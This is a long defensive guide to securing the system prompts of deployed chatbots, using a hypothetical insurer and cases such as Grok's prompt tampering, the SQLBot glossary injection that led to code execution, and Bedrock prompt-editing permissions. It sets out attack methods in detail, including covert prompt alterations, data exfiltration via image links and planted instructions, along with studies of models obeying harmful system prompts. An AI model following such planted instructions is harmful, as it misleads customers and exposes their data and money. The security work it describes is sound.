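Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

When answering unrelated questions, Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which largely lack evidence. In an example from Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, someone who asked about baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got an explanation of those claims and of a controversial anti-apartheid song. Platformer reports that such replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. xAI did not explain the incident until late the next day.

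xAI said the change to Grok's prompt had bypassed its code review process for prompts. It announced it would publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour team to handle bad answers that automated systems missed. It had already reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

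xAI did not name the person responsible, quote the altered text or say where it stored the prompt. "Code review" suggests that prompt changes normally went through the same process as software, but the unauthorised change could have gone into a code repository, a configuration service or a database. The promised check on employees points to an insider. One of Grok's own replies also blamed a "rogue employee", but that is not evidence, because a chatbot cannot see who edited its prompt.

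xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls that in February Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change. The Decoder (2025) adds that xAI left it unclear whether the May change also caused Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust death toll. After one confirmed case of tampering, people can reasonably suspect it behind any strange answer.

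Users spotted the May change quickly because the replies were public and wildly off topic. The insurer's customers each see only their own chat, and someone who gets a false phone number for burst pipes has no reason to doubt it.

### Sixteen hours in July

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. The company did not attribute the behavior to tampering.

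xAI says it ran experiments to find the instructions responsible and identified three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of a post, and the last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, Grok followed these lines by producing more.

The stated duration is consistent with the other reported times. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. ends at 3 p.m. Pacific on 8 July, which is 6 p.m. Eastern. Engadget reports that Grok's replies stopped that evening, which fits if Engadget was using Eastern time. xAI noticed the bad replies that morning, so the update stayed live for at least about three more hours. The insurer should therefore estimate the time until it repairs the prompt, which may be much later than when somebody first notices a problem.

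The stated cause is harder to check because outsiders cannot rerun xAI's experiments on the live system. Musk's first explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", is consistent with instructions to mirror users. But Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for. Mirroring explains those less well, unless earlier posts in the thread had a similar tone.

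None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews, and a reviewer looking for sinister wording might well have approved them. xAI had promised its round-the-clock team less than eight weeks earlier. An insurer with a smaller staff and private chats should not assume it would respond faster.

### False advice under test

Experiments give a better idea of how often models follow a harmful system prompt. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) told five models to answer health questions incorrectly in a convincing scientific tone. They asked each model ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 contained disinformation, such as the claim that garlic can replace antibiotics. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of its 20 answers.

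Guo and Cai tested blunt and subtle alterations on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three DeepSeek models. The models had to judge the emotion in a sentence, recognise spam, find security flaws in code, answer logic questions and compare decimals. Blunt instructions worked on every model and task. For example, when told in the system prompt that a piece of code had no vulnerabilities, a model missed flaws it had previously found.

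One of the subtler methods was to add worked examples with correct answers but faulty reasoning. An example might conclude that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7, but the same reasoning would make 7.18 greater than 7.8. Such examples typically worked on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, but worked less well on large reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and had little effect on the smallest DeepSeek model. Guo and Cai report grades of effectiveness instead of percentages, so the insurer can't take a failure rate from their study.

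An intruder could use the same trick on the insurer by adding an example in which the assistant rightly tells a customer that a claim is not covered, but gives the pipe's age as the reason. The assistant might then discourage valid claims from other customers with old pipes. A claims manager who checked only whether the decision in the example was right would approve the example.

Users could do little to correct this. Guo and Cai found that asking DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step did not protect it. In the decimal task, users got the right answer only if they spelled out the correct procedure, and in the security task, even hints about the likely flaws did not help.

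An altered prompt can also affect answers on only one subject. Pham and Le (2025) built prompts in *PARASITE* that made a model answer a chosen question wrongly but otherwise behave normally. Their software first used a language model to rewrite a prompt until it began to have this effect. It then tried small changes, such as typos and synonyms, and kept those that helped make the chosen answer wrong while preserving normal behavior elsewhere. This cost about $2 per targeted question.

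For each model, the researchers targeted questions that it had answered correctly with an ordinary handwritten prompt, then tested reworded versions. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Model | Targeted questions, ordinary prompt | Targeted questions, altered prompt | Other questions, ordinary prompt | Other questions, altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
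| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 49% | 52% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.5% | 65% | 52% | 40% |

On GPT-4o mini, the altered prompt would have looked like an improvement on a general test of quality. The sample was small, with ten targeted questions per commercial model, and each conversation had one question and answer. Pham and Le also gave themselves a harder task than an intruder at the insurer would face. They assumed the attacker would publish prompts for others to download, so they kept the wording unlike the targeted question. An intruder who can write to an unmonitored database row can name the subject and the false answer in the prompt.

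### Missing refusals and confidential data

An intruder can also do harm by deleting text. Suppose the insurer's prompt tells the assistant not to judge whether wet electrical wiring is safe, and to refer the customer to an electrician. Without that instruction, the assistant may give its own opinion. Deleting text removes the operator's extra restrictions but not the refusals the model learned in training.

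Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in tests on Anthropic's own chat service, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. Deleting those instructions would remove that improvement.

An altered prompt could also tell the assistant to put confidential data in its answers. The assistant could repeat internal procedures from the documents it searches, although no wording can make `lookup_policy` fetch another customer's policy. It could also put a customer's details into the web address of an image on the intruder's server. If the chat window loads images from any site, the customer's browser would send those details to that server.

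Customers may also supply the data themselves. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan and Such, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people in which chatbots with system prompts designed to draw out personal information obtained significantly more of it than ordinary chatbots. The most effective strategies drew on the social side of privacy and did little to make people feel at risk.

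An insurance assistant has good reasons to ask for an address and a description of the house, so a request for card details "to confirm the policy" might not seem odd. The answers would go into the chat history, which `app_main` can read, so an intruder who used that account to change the prompt could also collect them.

### How a glossary led to code on a server

The worst effects come from what the application does with the model's output. SQLBot, for example, turns ordinary questions about data into database queries, and organisations can give it a glossary of their own terms, such as "active customer". NIST's *CVE-2026-32622 Detail*, published in March 2026, describes three flaws that together let someone use this glossary to run code on the server.

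1. A logged-in user with no special rights uploads a spreadsheet of terms. SQLBot does not check whether the user has permission.
2. SQLBot stores the descriptions without checking them, although one contains instructions for the model.
3. When someone asks a relevant question, SQLBot inserts the description into the system prompt, with nothing to mark it as untrusted data.
4. The model follows the instructions and writes a PostgreSQL command that starts another program.
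5. SQLBot runs the command, and the program starts on the server with the rights of the `postgres` user.

Because the attacker never edits the main system prompt, the insurer should check everything its application inserts into the prompt, including details customers can edit, such as their names. An instruction hidden in a name would affect only that customer's conversations, but one in a shared glossary could affect everyone's.

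The flaw affects versions up to 1.5.0, and version 1.6.0 fixes it. MITRE's *SQLBot* (2026) gives a severity of 8.6 out of 10 and includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA rates the technical impact as total and lists exploitation as proof of concept, meaning the attack has been demonstrated but there are no known real attacks.

The instructions in the glossary were dangerous because SQLBot's database account had such broad privileges. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-32622* recommends an account that is not a superuser and cannot start programs from PostgreSQL. With that change, the model could still write the malicious command, but the database would reject it. The attacker might still get false figures into a report or read tables the account could access, but could not take over the server this way.

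The insurer can find its own upper limit by assuming that the model will do whatever an altered prompt tells it to.

| What the assistant can use | The most an altered prompt could do with it |
|---|---|
| Text answers only | Mislead customers or collect their details |
| `check_weather` | Ask about the wrong place or date |
| `lookup_policy` | Read the policy of the customer in the conversation |
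| `open_claim` | Open false claims, some of which the claims system would pay |
| A database tool with SQLBot's rights | Run programs on the server |

The claims system limits automatic payments to £1,500 per customer, but it has no limit on the total. An altered prompt could make the model open a false claim in every conversation, so 10,000 customers could in theory receive £15 million in total. The money would go to the customers' own accounts, and the insurer could try to recover it, but that would be slow and unpleasant. A daily cap on all automatic payments, set a little above the usual amount, would limit the loss whatever the prompt contained.

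The insurer should also look at the tool list, which is part of the prompt record. If the application enables the tools on that list without checking them, an intruder can add one that the support assistant was never meant to have. The maximum harm then depends on every tool the application can run, unless the code contains a separate list of the tools this assistant is allowed to use.

These limits do not apply to what customers do on the assistant's advice, such as ringing a fraudster's number.

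### What the model's training may resist

Training is most likely to help when the new instructions are obviously harmful and the model has enough knowledge to recognise them. In the health experiment by Modi and colleagues, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted at all.

A later audit had more hopeful results. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, by Modi, Alex and colleagues, tested six chatbots with 90 prompts in November 2025. ChatGPT and Claude produced no health disinformation, but Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses when the researchers disguised their requests. The researchers made these requests as users, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models respond to false instructions from an operator, which models normally give more weight.

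Newer models are not necessarily better at resisting harmful system prompts. Anthropic was already examining "excessive compliance with harmful system-prompt instructions" in Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its September 2026 system card reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 goes along more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows are false, if it judges them to be low-harm. Mythos 5.1 is also Anthropic's most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of prompt injections hidden in retrieved content, but that robustness may not help against tampering, which changes the system prompt itself.

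Training may keep the insurer's assistant from telling customers that live wires are safe to touch, even if an altered prompt instructs it to. Training offers little protection against a false phone number or deadline, because the model never learned the real ones. If the assistant retrieves the policy document with the correct thirty-day deadline, it might detect the conflict, but the insurer would have to test that. A request for more personal details or an unnecessary call to `open_claim` would also look much like normal work.

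The prompt record also contains the model settings. If these include the choice of model, an intruder can switch to one that is less resistant to harmful instructions. The insurer should base its estimate on the least resistant model the application will accept.

### From six hours to 200 customers

For harm that occurs one conversation at a time, the insurer can multiply four numbers:

affected conversations = *r* × *t* × *a* × *p*

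Here *r* is the number of conversations per hour, *t* is the number of hours until the insurer repairs the prompt, *a* is the share of conversations about the altered subject, and *p* is the share of those in which the model follows the alteration.

With 40,000 conversations a day, *r* is about 1,667 an hour. An alteration that lasts six hours reaches 10,000 conversations. If it changes the emergency number for burst pipes, and 2% of customers ask about burst pipes, *a* is 0.02. The insurer should set *p* at 1, since nothing would cause the model to reject the number. The result is 200 affected conversations.

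If a quarter of those customers ring the fraudster and lose £800 each, their losses come to £40,000. The quarter and the £800 are guesses, which the insurer should replace with figures from its own experience of fraud. It should also adjust *r* for the time of day, because six hours overnight may bring far fewer conversations than six hours after a storm.

Time can matter more than the share of conversations affected:

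| Alteration | Share affected | Time until repair | Conversations reached | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political message in every answer | 100% | 1 hour | 1,667 | 1,667 |
| False emergency number | 2% | 6 hours | 10,000 | 200 |
| False emergency number, live as long as Grok's July update | 2% | 16 hours | 26,667 | 533 |
| Reporting deadline of seven days instead of thirty | 2% | 30 days | 1,200,000 | 24,000 |

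The political message would cause the most embarrassment, but the false deadline could cost customers far more money. If one in a hundred of the 24,000 customers gave up a valid claim worth £2,000, they would lose £480,000 in total. The insurer's accounts would show fewer claims and lower costs, which its managers might mistake for an improvement.

The number of conversations the altered prompt reached matters, as well as the number it affected. If the insurer cannot tell which of the 10,000 customers got the false emergency number, it may have to contact them all. If its chat logs record the assistant's answers, it can search them for the false number and write only to the 200 people who received it.

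The formula does not work for harm that needs only one success. If the insurer gave its assistant a database tool as powerful as SQLBot's, an intruder could change the prompt, start a conversation and take over the server within minutes. Repairing the prompt after six hours, or even after one, would be too late.

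## Controlling who can change a prompt

Someone with a single stolen password could cause any of those losses at the insurer, because `app_main` can change `prompt_config` and nobody has to approve the new text. Before it fixes either problem, the insurer has to decide where to keep the master copy of the prompt, which people edit and every other copy comes from.

### Where to keep the master copy

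Storing prompts in a source code repository gives strong protection for little new work. An attacker who exploits an SQL injection flaw in the application cannot reach the repository, which also records who changed each line. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends that a production prompt go through the same peer review, automated tests and approval as code. However, AWS notes that this method often slows changes by shutting out people who don't use developers' tools, such as the insurer's claims managers. The protection fails if someone can bypass the review, as happened at xAI in May 2025.

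If the prompts are in a separate database, the application can still pick up a new version within a minute, and claims managers can use an ordinary editing page. An intruder who gets into the customer database through a search box does not automatically get into the prompt database, because a PostgreSQL connection reaches only one database unless an administrator has linked it to another. The insurer would have to build the version history and the approval step itself.

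A managed registry comes with numbered versions and an editing page. Prowler, a cloud security scanner, checks for managed prompts in *Amazon Bedrock Prompt Management prompts exist in the region*, on the grounds that prompts scattered across applications have no central oversight, versioning or audit. It rates their absence as low severity, which seems right, since a registry with loose permissions is no safer than a database table. A registry is separate from the application's database, but anyone who obtains an access key with editing rights may be able to change the prompt from anywhere on the internet.

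The insurer currently keeps its prompts in a table in the shared database. This is as fast as using a separate database and cheaper to run, but it doesn't provide the same isolation.

AWS also describes a hybrid in which the repository holds the auditable master copy and a registry gives everyone else a convenient place to edit. This works if the team decides in advance which copy takes precedence when the two differ.

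A team of engineers who edit their prompt once a month should probably keep it in the repository. The insurer's claims managers edit theirs most weeks, so the insurer chooses a separate database. The release system that already puts the insurer's new code live also saves each published prompt to the repository, where no database account can alter it.

### Three accounts for reading, editing and publishing

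Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its task needs. The insurer creates three accounts for its prompts:

- `prompt_serve` belongs to the application and reads published prompts.
- `prompt_edit` belongs to the editing page and saves drafts in a new table, `prompt_drafts`.
- `prompt_publish` belongs to the release system and copies approved drafts into `prompt_config`.

In PostgreSQL, the rights take six lines:

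```
ALTER TABLE prompt_config OWNER TO prompt_owner;
REVOKE ALL ON prompt_config, prompt_drafts FROM PUBLIC, app_main, reports;
GRANT SELECT ON prompt_config TO prompt_serve, prompt_edit, prompt_publish;
GRANT SELECT ON prompt_drafts TO prompt_edit, prompt_publish;
GRANT INSERT (assistant, body, reason) ON prompt_drafts TO prompt_edit;
GRANT INSERT ON prompt_config TO prompt_publish;
```

The first line transfers ownership of the table to `prompt_owner`, an account that nobody can log in with. This is necessary because the account that creates a table owns it and can restore any right that someone takes away. The new drafts table belongs to `prompt_owner` from the start.

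None of the three accounts can change or delete an existing row. Each save adds a numbered draft, each release adds a numbered version, and the application loads the highest-numbered version. Each approval applies to a specific draft number, so an editor can't alter a draft after a colleague has approved it.

The fifth line lets the editing page fill in only the assistant's name, the prompt text and the reason for the change. The release system carries over the model settings and the tool list from the current version. A claims manager can therefore reword a question about leaks but cannot give the assistant a database tool.

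These lines also work in the shared database, so the insurer can run them today and move the tables later. It should still move them, because if `app_main` owns the schema (the part of the database that contains the tables), it can delete `prompt_config` and create another table with the same name, even if it has no rights to the original table.

After the change, an attacker exploiting an injection flaw like Lilli's in the search of past chats could reach the chat history but not the prompt. Someone who stole the `prompt_serve` password could only read prompts, and an attacker exploiting a flaw in the editing page could at most add drafts, which a reviewer could reject. Database administrators can still change anything, which is one reason for the application to check a signature on each prompt it loads.

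### Keeping fifty brokers apart in one table

Grants apply to whole tables or columns, so they cannot separate one customer's rows from another's in a shared table. Suppose the insurer licenses its assistant to fifty brokers, each with its own prompt wording. Every broker needs to save drafts, but none should be able to see another broker's drafts or save a draft in another broker's name.

Row-level security makes PostgreSQL apply a condition to every row. The insurer gives each broker a database account in a group called `brokers`. The group has the same grants as `prompt_edit`, plus the right to fill in a `broker` column. The insurer then adds:

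```
ALTER TABLE prompt_drafts ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_drafts ON prompt_drafts TO brokers
  USING (broker = current_user);
CREATE POLICY release_reads ON prompt_drafts FOR SELECT TO prompt_publish
  USING (true);
```

The `own_drafts` policy covers reading and adding drafts. A broker whose account is `harbour` sees only Harbour's drafts and gets an error if it tries to add one under another name. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, once row security is on, an ordinary account without a policy sees no rows, so the release system needs its own policy.

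Row security makes the database add the condition "only this broker's rows" to every query. Otherwise, programmers would have to add it themselves, and forgetting it once could show Harbour's drafts to the other 49 brokers.

Many applications use one database account for all customers and set a session variable to identify the customer making each request. A policy can check that variable instead of the account name. This still protects the data when a developer leaves the customer condition out of a query, but it is weaker against SQL injection, because an injected command may be able to change the variable.

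PostgreSQL doesn't apply the policies to superusers, accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute or, normally, the table's owner. An application that connects as the owner can therefore read and write all fifty brokers' rows, even though the policies are switched on and look correct. `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` applies the policies to the owner too, but not to superusers. Row security also doesn't cover `TRUNCATE`, which empties a whole table.

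A tester can also easily misread the result. If a table's grants allow updates and someone tries to update another customer's row, PostgreSQL may report zero rows changed instead of an error. The tester should log in with the account the application uses, try the change, and then check the row.

### Moltbook's public key

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral in January 2026 with no row-level security on its database. It used Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases and lets websites query them directly through an API. A website on Supabase sends every visitor's browser a key for these queries. The key is meant to be public, because row-level security should limit what its holder can do.

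In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz describes finding the key within minutes and using it, without logging in, to reach every table. The database held 1.5 million agents' access tokens, about 35,000 email addresses, private messages and the agents' posts. It did not hold operators' system prompts, but a prompt table with the same settings would have been just as exposed. Moltbook's agents also read one another's posts, so an outsider could have planted prompt injections for thousands of them to read.

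Wiz reported the problem late on 31 January. Moltbook's first fix, at 23:29 UTC, secured the tables that held tokens and email addresses. An hour later Wiz found that it could still edit other people's posts, and proved it by changing a live one. That edit is firmer evidence of write access than CodeWall gave for Lilli. Moltbook blocked such edits at 00:44, 75 minutes after the first fix, but the new restrictions also stopped Wiz from restoring the original post.

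The posts were public, so a team looking for leaked secrets had little reason to worry about that table. The insurer could make the same mistake with its cleaned-up prompt.

Grants could have provided a second barrier, but Supabase by default gave its API roles the right to read, add, change and delete rows in every new table in the standard schema. Supabase (2026) announced in April that new tables would need explicit grants, from 30 May by default for new projects and from 30 October for existing ones. It explained that AI agents and scripts now create many tables without human review. Existing tables keep their old grants, so an operator with an older prompt table has to revoke them by hand.

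Supabase's *Securing your API* recommends protecting every exposed table with both grants, which control which roles can access it, and row-level security, which controls which rows those roles can access. Browsers rarely need to reach a prompt table, so the safest choice is to grant the public role no access to it.

Supabase also issues secret keys for use on servers, and its *Securing your data* warns that these bypass row-level security. An operator that uses a secret key for every task on its server creates the same problem as `app_main`.

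### Approving a change

Database accounts control which program can publish a prompt, but they don't ensure that the text is right. The insurer's release system therefore publishes a draft only after someone other than its writer has approved it. The reviewer approves the draft in the release system, under a separate login. If approval took place on the editing page, an intruder who took over the page could approve their own draft.

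The reviewer needs to see exactly what changed, because a reader could easily miss a reporting deadline that has gone from thirty days to seven in a 1,400-word prompt. A comparison that highlights added and deleted words makes such a change obvious. It should cover the whole prompt record, including the model and the tool list, and mark invisible characters. The reviewer should also check changed facts at the source, for example by comparing a new deadline with the policy document or calling a new emergency number to see who answers.

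Some wording has effects that no reviewer would predict, so the release system also tests each draft. It might run each of sixty customer questions three times, because the model's answers vary. Some questions have a fixed answer, such as the emergency number, the deadline or the advice to call an electrician about wet wiring. The 180 conversations should take a few minutes if they run in parallel.

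The insurer keeps the expected answers in the code repository, where they can't be changed from the editing page. If an intruder could change the emergency number in both the prompt and the test, the false number would pass. The tests don't cover every subject, so the reviewer still has to catch any change that affects only untested ones.

Sometimes the insurer can't wait for a reviewer. If the emergency number stops working at two in the morning, the claims manager on call must be able to publish a correction alone. Staff would soon use this route for everything if it were merely faster, so the insurer makes it inconvenient in other ways:

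- The emergency version expires after four hours, and the application returns to the last approved version unless a second person has approved the new one.
- The release system allows one emergency version in any 24 hours.
- It alerts the head of claims and the security team at once.
- It still runs the tests.

An intruder who took over the on-call manager's login could also use this route. The test for the emergency number should stop that particular fraud, but about 133 customers would ask about burst pipes in four hours, and a similar untested change could reach about that many before it expired.

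These limits aren't needed for switching the assistant off, or for restoring the previous approved version if its facts are still correct.

### The permission to edit Bedrock's prompts

In a managed cloud registry, the provider's permissions replace database grants. In a March 2026 article in The Hacker News, the security company XM Cyber described eight ways to attack applications built on Amazon Bedrock, including editing the prompts stored there. A person or program with the `bedrock:UpdatePrompt` permission can change a prompt that several applications share, and the change takes effect without redeploying them. In one of XM Cyber's examples, the attacker adds an instruction to include a link to their site in every answer.

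The attack requires an intruder to control an identity that already has `UpdatePrompt`, the permission to edit prompts, so it is not a flaw in Bedrock. The risk depends on how many identities have this permission unnecessarily, and AWS's documentation makes it easy to grant it by mistake. According to AWS's *Prerequisites for running model inference*, an application needs `InvokeModel` to call a model and `RenderPrompt` to use a managed prompt. The sample policy in *Prerequisites for prompt management* (2026) combines these with the rights to create, change, version and delete prompts, and applies them to every resource in the account. This is convenient for a person who manages prompts, but an engineer who copies the policy to the application's role lets the application rewrite its own instructions.

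AWS says that operators can narrow the policy by leaving out actions or naming particular resources. Parizer and Peleg, researchers at the security company Varonis, likewise advise separating the permissions of the role that runs an application from those of the role that deploys it. The insurer's three accounts would translate like this:

| Role | Needs | Should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Application | `InvokeModel`, `RenderPrompt` | `UpdatePrompt`, `CreatePromptVersion`, `DeletePrompt` |
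| Editors | `GetPrompt`, `UpdatePrompt`, and `InvokeModel` and `RenderPrompt` for trying out drafts | `CreatePromptVersion`, `DeletePrompt` |
| Release system | `GetPrompt`, `CreatePromptVersion` | `UpdatePrompt`, `DeletePrompt` |

The operator should also check who can edit related settings. XM Cyber notes that `UpdateAgent` lets an intruder rewrite a Bedrock agent's base prompt, and `UpdateGuardrail` lets an intruder weaken the filters around a model.

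The effect of an unauthorised edit also depends on which version the application requests. AWS's *UpdatePrompt* specifies that an update changes only the working draft. According to AWS's *GetPrompt*, an application that fetches the prompt without naming a version gets that draft, so its next fetch returns the intruder's text. An application can instead be pinned, meaning that it always requests the same numbered version. Each numbered version is a static snapshot, so editing the draft does not affect a pinned application.

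To get past pinning, the intruder has to create version 8 and make the application load it. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* (2026) lists a separate permission for creating a version. Whether the intruder can make the application load that version depends on where the operator keeps the version number. If the number is in the application's code, changing it takes a software release, which gives up much of the speed of runtime loading. Keeping it in a setting that only the release system can change preserves that speed. But if the intruder's identity can also edit the setting, pinning adds one more step and little protection. An application that always loads the newest version gets even less protection.

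A prompt can change between approval and publication. A request to AWS's *CreatePromptVersion* contains no prompt text, because Bedrock copies the current draft. If a reviewer approves the draft on Tuesday and the release system publishes it on Wednesday, the published version will include any edits made in between. It is safer to create the numbered version first, have the reviewer read that version, and only then point the application to it.

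When an application uses a managed prompt through Converse, Bedrock's interface for conversations, AWS does not let it send its own system text or tool definitions. Operators therefore also can't add a fixed safety paragraph from their own code. Whoever controls the managed prompt controls the system text and the tool definitions, which makes a separate list of permitted tools in the application's code more important.

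### Which edits can stay quick

If the insurer's team published a change every working day and each review took fifteen minutes, reviewing would take about 60 hours a year. That time would cost little compared with a single fraud through a false emergency number. The delay is probably harder to accept. A claims manager who has to wait until the next day to correct one sentence will look for a way round the process. According to AWS's guidance, overly complex access controls lead people to do this.

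Most daily edits are experiments, so they don't need a review. AWS's *Deploy a prompt to your application using versions in Prompt management* describes how a team can keep changing a draft and create a version only when it is satisfied. A claims manager might try ten wordings in the test system and publish one. The insurer can also review each day's edits together, so that several small corrections need only one comparison and one test run.

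| Edit | Who has to agree | When customers see it |
|---|---|---|
| A draft in the test system | Nobody | Not until someone publishes it |
| Switching on a storm notice from an approved list | Nobody | Within about a minute |
| The tone or the order of questions | One colleague | The same day |
| A phone number, deadline, link or refusal rule | One colleague, who checks the source | The same day |
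| The model or the tool list | An engineer and the security team | With the next software release |

The storm notice can go live without a review because the manager only chooses an approved sentence and sets an end date. At worst, an intruder could announce a storm that isn't happening. If the manager could type the notice freely, unreviewed text could enter the prompt, much as it can through SQLBot's glossary.

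The release system should classify each edit, because someone in a hurry may describe a more serious edit as a change of tone. It can send any edit that involves a digit or a web address to the stricter review. Refusal rules often contain neither, so the insurer marks those passages in the prompt, and edits inside them also go to the stricter review. Someone could still weaken a rule by adding a sentence elsewhere, so one colleague needs to read even a change of tone.

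## Verifying the prompt before each use

The insurer's new accounts and approvals control how a prompt normally gets into `prompt_config`, but the application still uses whatever is stored there. A database administrator, or anyone who steals an administrator's password, can change a row directly. An engineer restoring an old backup after a fault might accidentally bring back last year's prompt. If the application runs an integrity check each time it loads a record, it can catch all of these changes, but the check works against an intruder only if it depends on something the intruder doesn't have.

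### Why a hash beside the prompt fails

A cryptographic hash function turns text of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same code, and changing "thirty days" to "seven days" gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The application can hash the record it has just loaded and compare the result with the hash of the approved record.

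If the insurer stores *d* in a column next to the prompt, an intruder who inserts a false emergency number can also compute the new hash and overwrite *d*, because the hash function is public and needs no key. The application then finds that the prompt matches its hash and accepts it. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) reports a test of the same attack on software that checks saved machine-learning models before a program loads them. In the test, which used files of simple Python objects, the software rejected a changed file that still had its old hash but accepted one whose hash had also been replaced.

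A hash in the same row can still detect accidental damage, such as an incomplete copy. To detect an intruder's changes, the insurer could put the hash in the application's code, which no database account can change. But then every edit to the prompt would need a software release, and the insurer would lose the benefit of loading the prompt at runtime.

### A shared key or a signature

A keyed code, or HMAC, mixes a secret key *K* into the hash of the record *M*: *t* = HMAC(*K*, *M*). An intruder who can change the row but doesn't have *K* cannot compute a valid *t*. But the application needs *K* to check the code, and anyone who has *K* can also create valid codes. In Dhekne's tests, the software rejected a replacement made with an unknown key and accepted one made with the shared key.

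The release system uses a private key to add a digital signature to each record, and the application checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. Software companies have long protected programs this way. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) recounts that Microsoft announced its system for signing Windows programs in 1996.

| Check | What the application holds | Who can make a false record that passes |
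|---|---|---|
| Hash in the same row | No key | Anyone who can change the row |
| HMAC | The secret key | Anyone who can change the row and has the secret key |
| Digital signature | The public key | Anyone who can change the row and use the private key |

An HMAC would be enough against an SQL injection that reaches only the database. A signature also protects the prompt if the application's secrets leak, for instance through a settings file on one of its servers, so the insurer chooses the signature. Verification adds little delay, since the application loads the prompt about once a minute and Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, cites about 56 microseconds to verify a signature made with Ed25519, a common method, on a 2011-era server processor.

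The public key has to stay outside the database, in the application's code. Otherwise an intruder could replace the prompt, the signature and the key together. The application must also reject any record that has no signature, or an intruder could bypass the check by deleting the signature.

### What the insurer signs

If the insurer signed only the prompt's text, an intruder could leave the text alone and change the tool list. So the release system signs the whole record as one document:

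```
{"assistant": "support",
 "body": "You answer questions about home insurance...",
 "broker": "harbour",
 "environment": "live",
 "expires": null,
 "model": {"name": "model-a", "temperature": 0.2},
 "tools": ["check_weather", "lookup_policy", "open_claim"],
 "version": 47}
```

Each field stops a different attack:

| Field | What an intruder could do if the signature left it out |
|---|---|
| `body` | Replace the emergency number |
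| `assistant` | Load the prompt of the claims staff's assistant, with its advice on spotting fraud, into the customers' chat |
| `broker` | Give another broker's customers Harbour's prompt, with Harbour's phone number |
| `environment` | Make a half-finished test prompt live |
| `version` | Relabel an old prompt as the newest |
| `model` | Switch to a model that is easier to mislead |
| `tools` | Add a tool the assistant was never meant to have |

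The `expires` field is for emergency versions, which one manager can publish alone for four hours. Without it, an intruder could keep such a version live indefinitely.

The signed document needs one fixed format because a signature covers exact characters. If a program writes 0.20 instead of 0.2, or puts the fields in another order, the document fails the check even though nothing important has changed. Dhekne's software and the insurer both sort the field names alphabetically and remove unnecessary spaces. (The line breaks above are only for readability.) The field names also prevent ambiguity. If the release system joined only the values, version 12 of an assistant called `support` and version 2 of one called `support1` would both begin with `support12`.

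The insurer stores the signed document in a plain text column. PostgreSQL's `jsonb` type would reorder the fields and break every signature. When the application loads a record, it takes these steps:

1. It verifies the signature over the stored document, exactly as it came from the database.
2. It reads the fields from that document and ignores any other columns in the row.
3. It compares the assistant, broker and environment with the ones it meant to load, which it knows from its own settings and the customer's login.
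4. It checks that the version is recent enough and has not expired.
5. It checks the model and each tool against the lists in its own code.

Step 2 prevents the easy mistake of verifying the signed document but then reading the prompt from a separate `body` column. An intruder could change that column and the check would still pass.

The application should verify the prompt after reading it from any cache that other programs can write to. Otherwise, someone with access to the cache could change the prompt after the check. The application can safely reuse a verified copy in its own memory for a minute.

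### Old prompts with valid signatures

A signature shows that the insurer once approved a prompt, but not that the prompt is still current. Suppose version 31 gives customers the emergency number of a contractor the insurer has since dropped. If an intruder with administrator rights deletes versions 32 to 47, the application loads version 31, now the highest it can find, and its signature is still valid. This is a replay attack. Dhekne's software accepted one in testing, as expected, because neither a hash nor an HMAC shows how recent a record is.

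To prevent replay, the insurer sets a minimum version number for each prompt. The number is in a setting outside the database, and only the release system can change it. If the minimum is 47, the application rejects version 31 even if its signature is valid. Keeping the highest version number used so far in the application's memory wouldn't be enough, because a server restart would erase it.

The release system publishes a new version first, waits a minute for cached copies to expire, and then raises the minimum version number. If it raised the minimum first, the only version a server could load might already be too old. An emergency version does not raise the minimum, so when emergency version 48 expires after four hours, the application can return to version 47. If the insurer wants to bring back older wording, the release system signs it again under a new number.

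### When the check fails

When a record fails the check, the application can either refuse service or use the last approved copy. It should never log a warning and use the failed record anyway.

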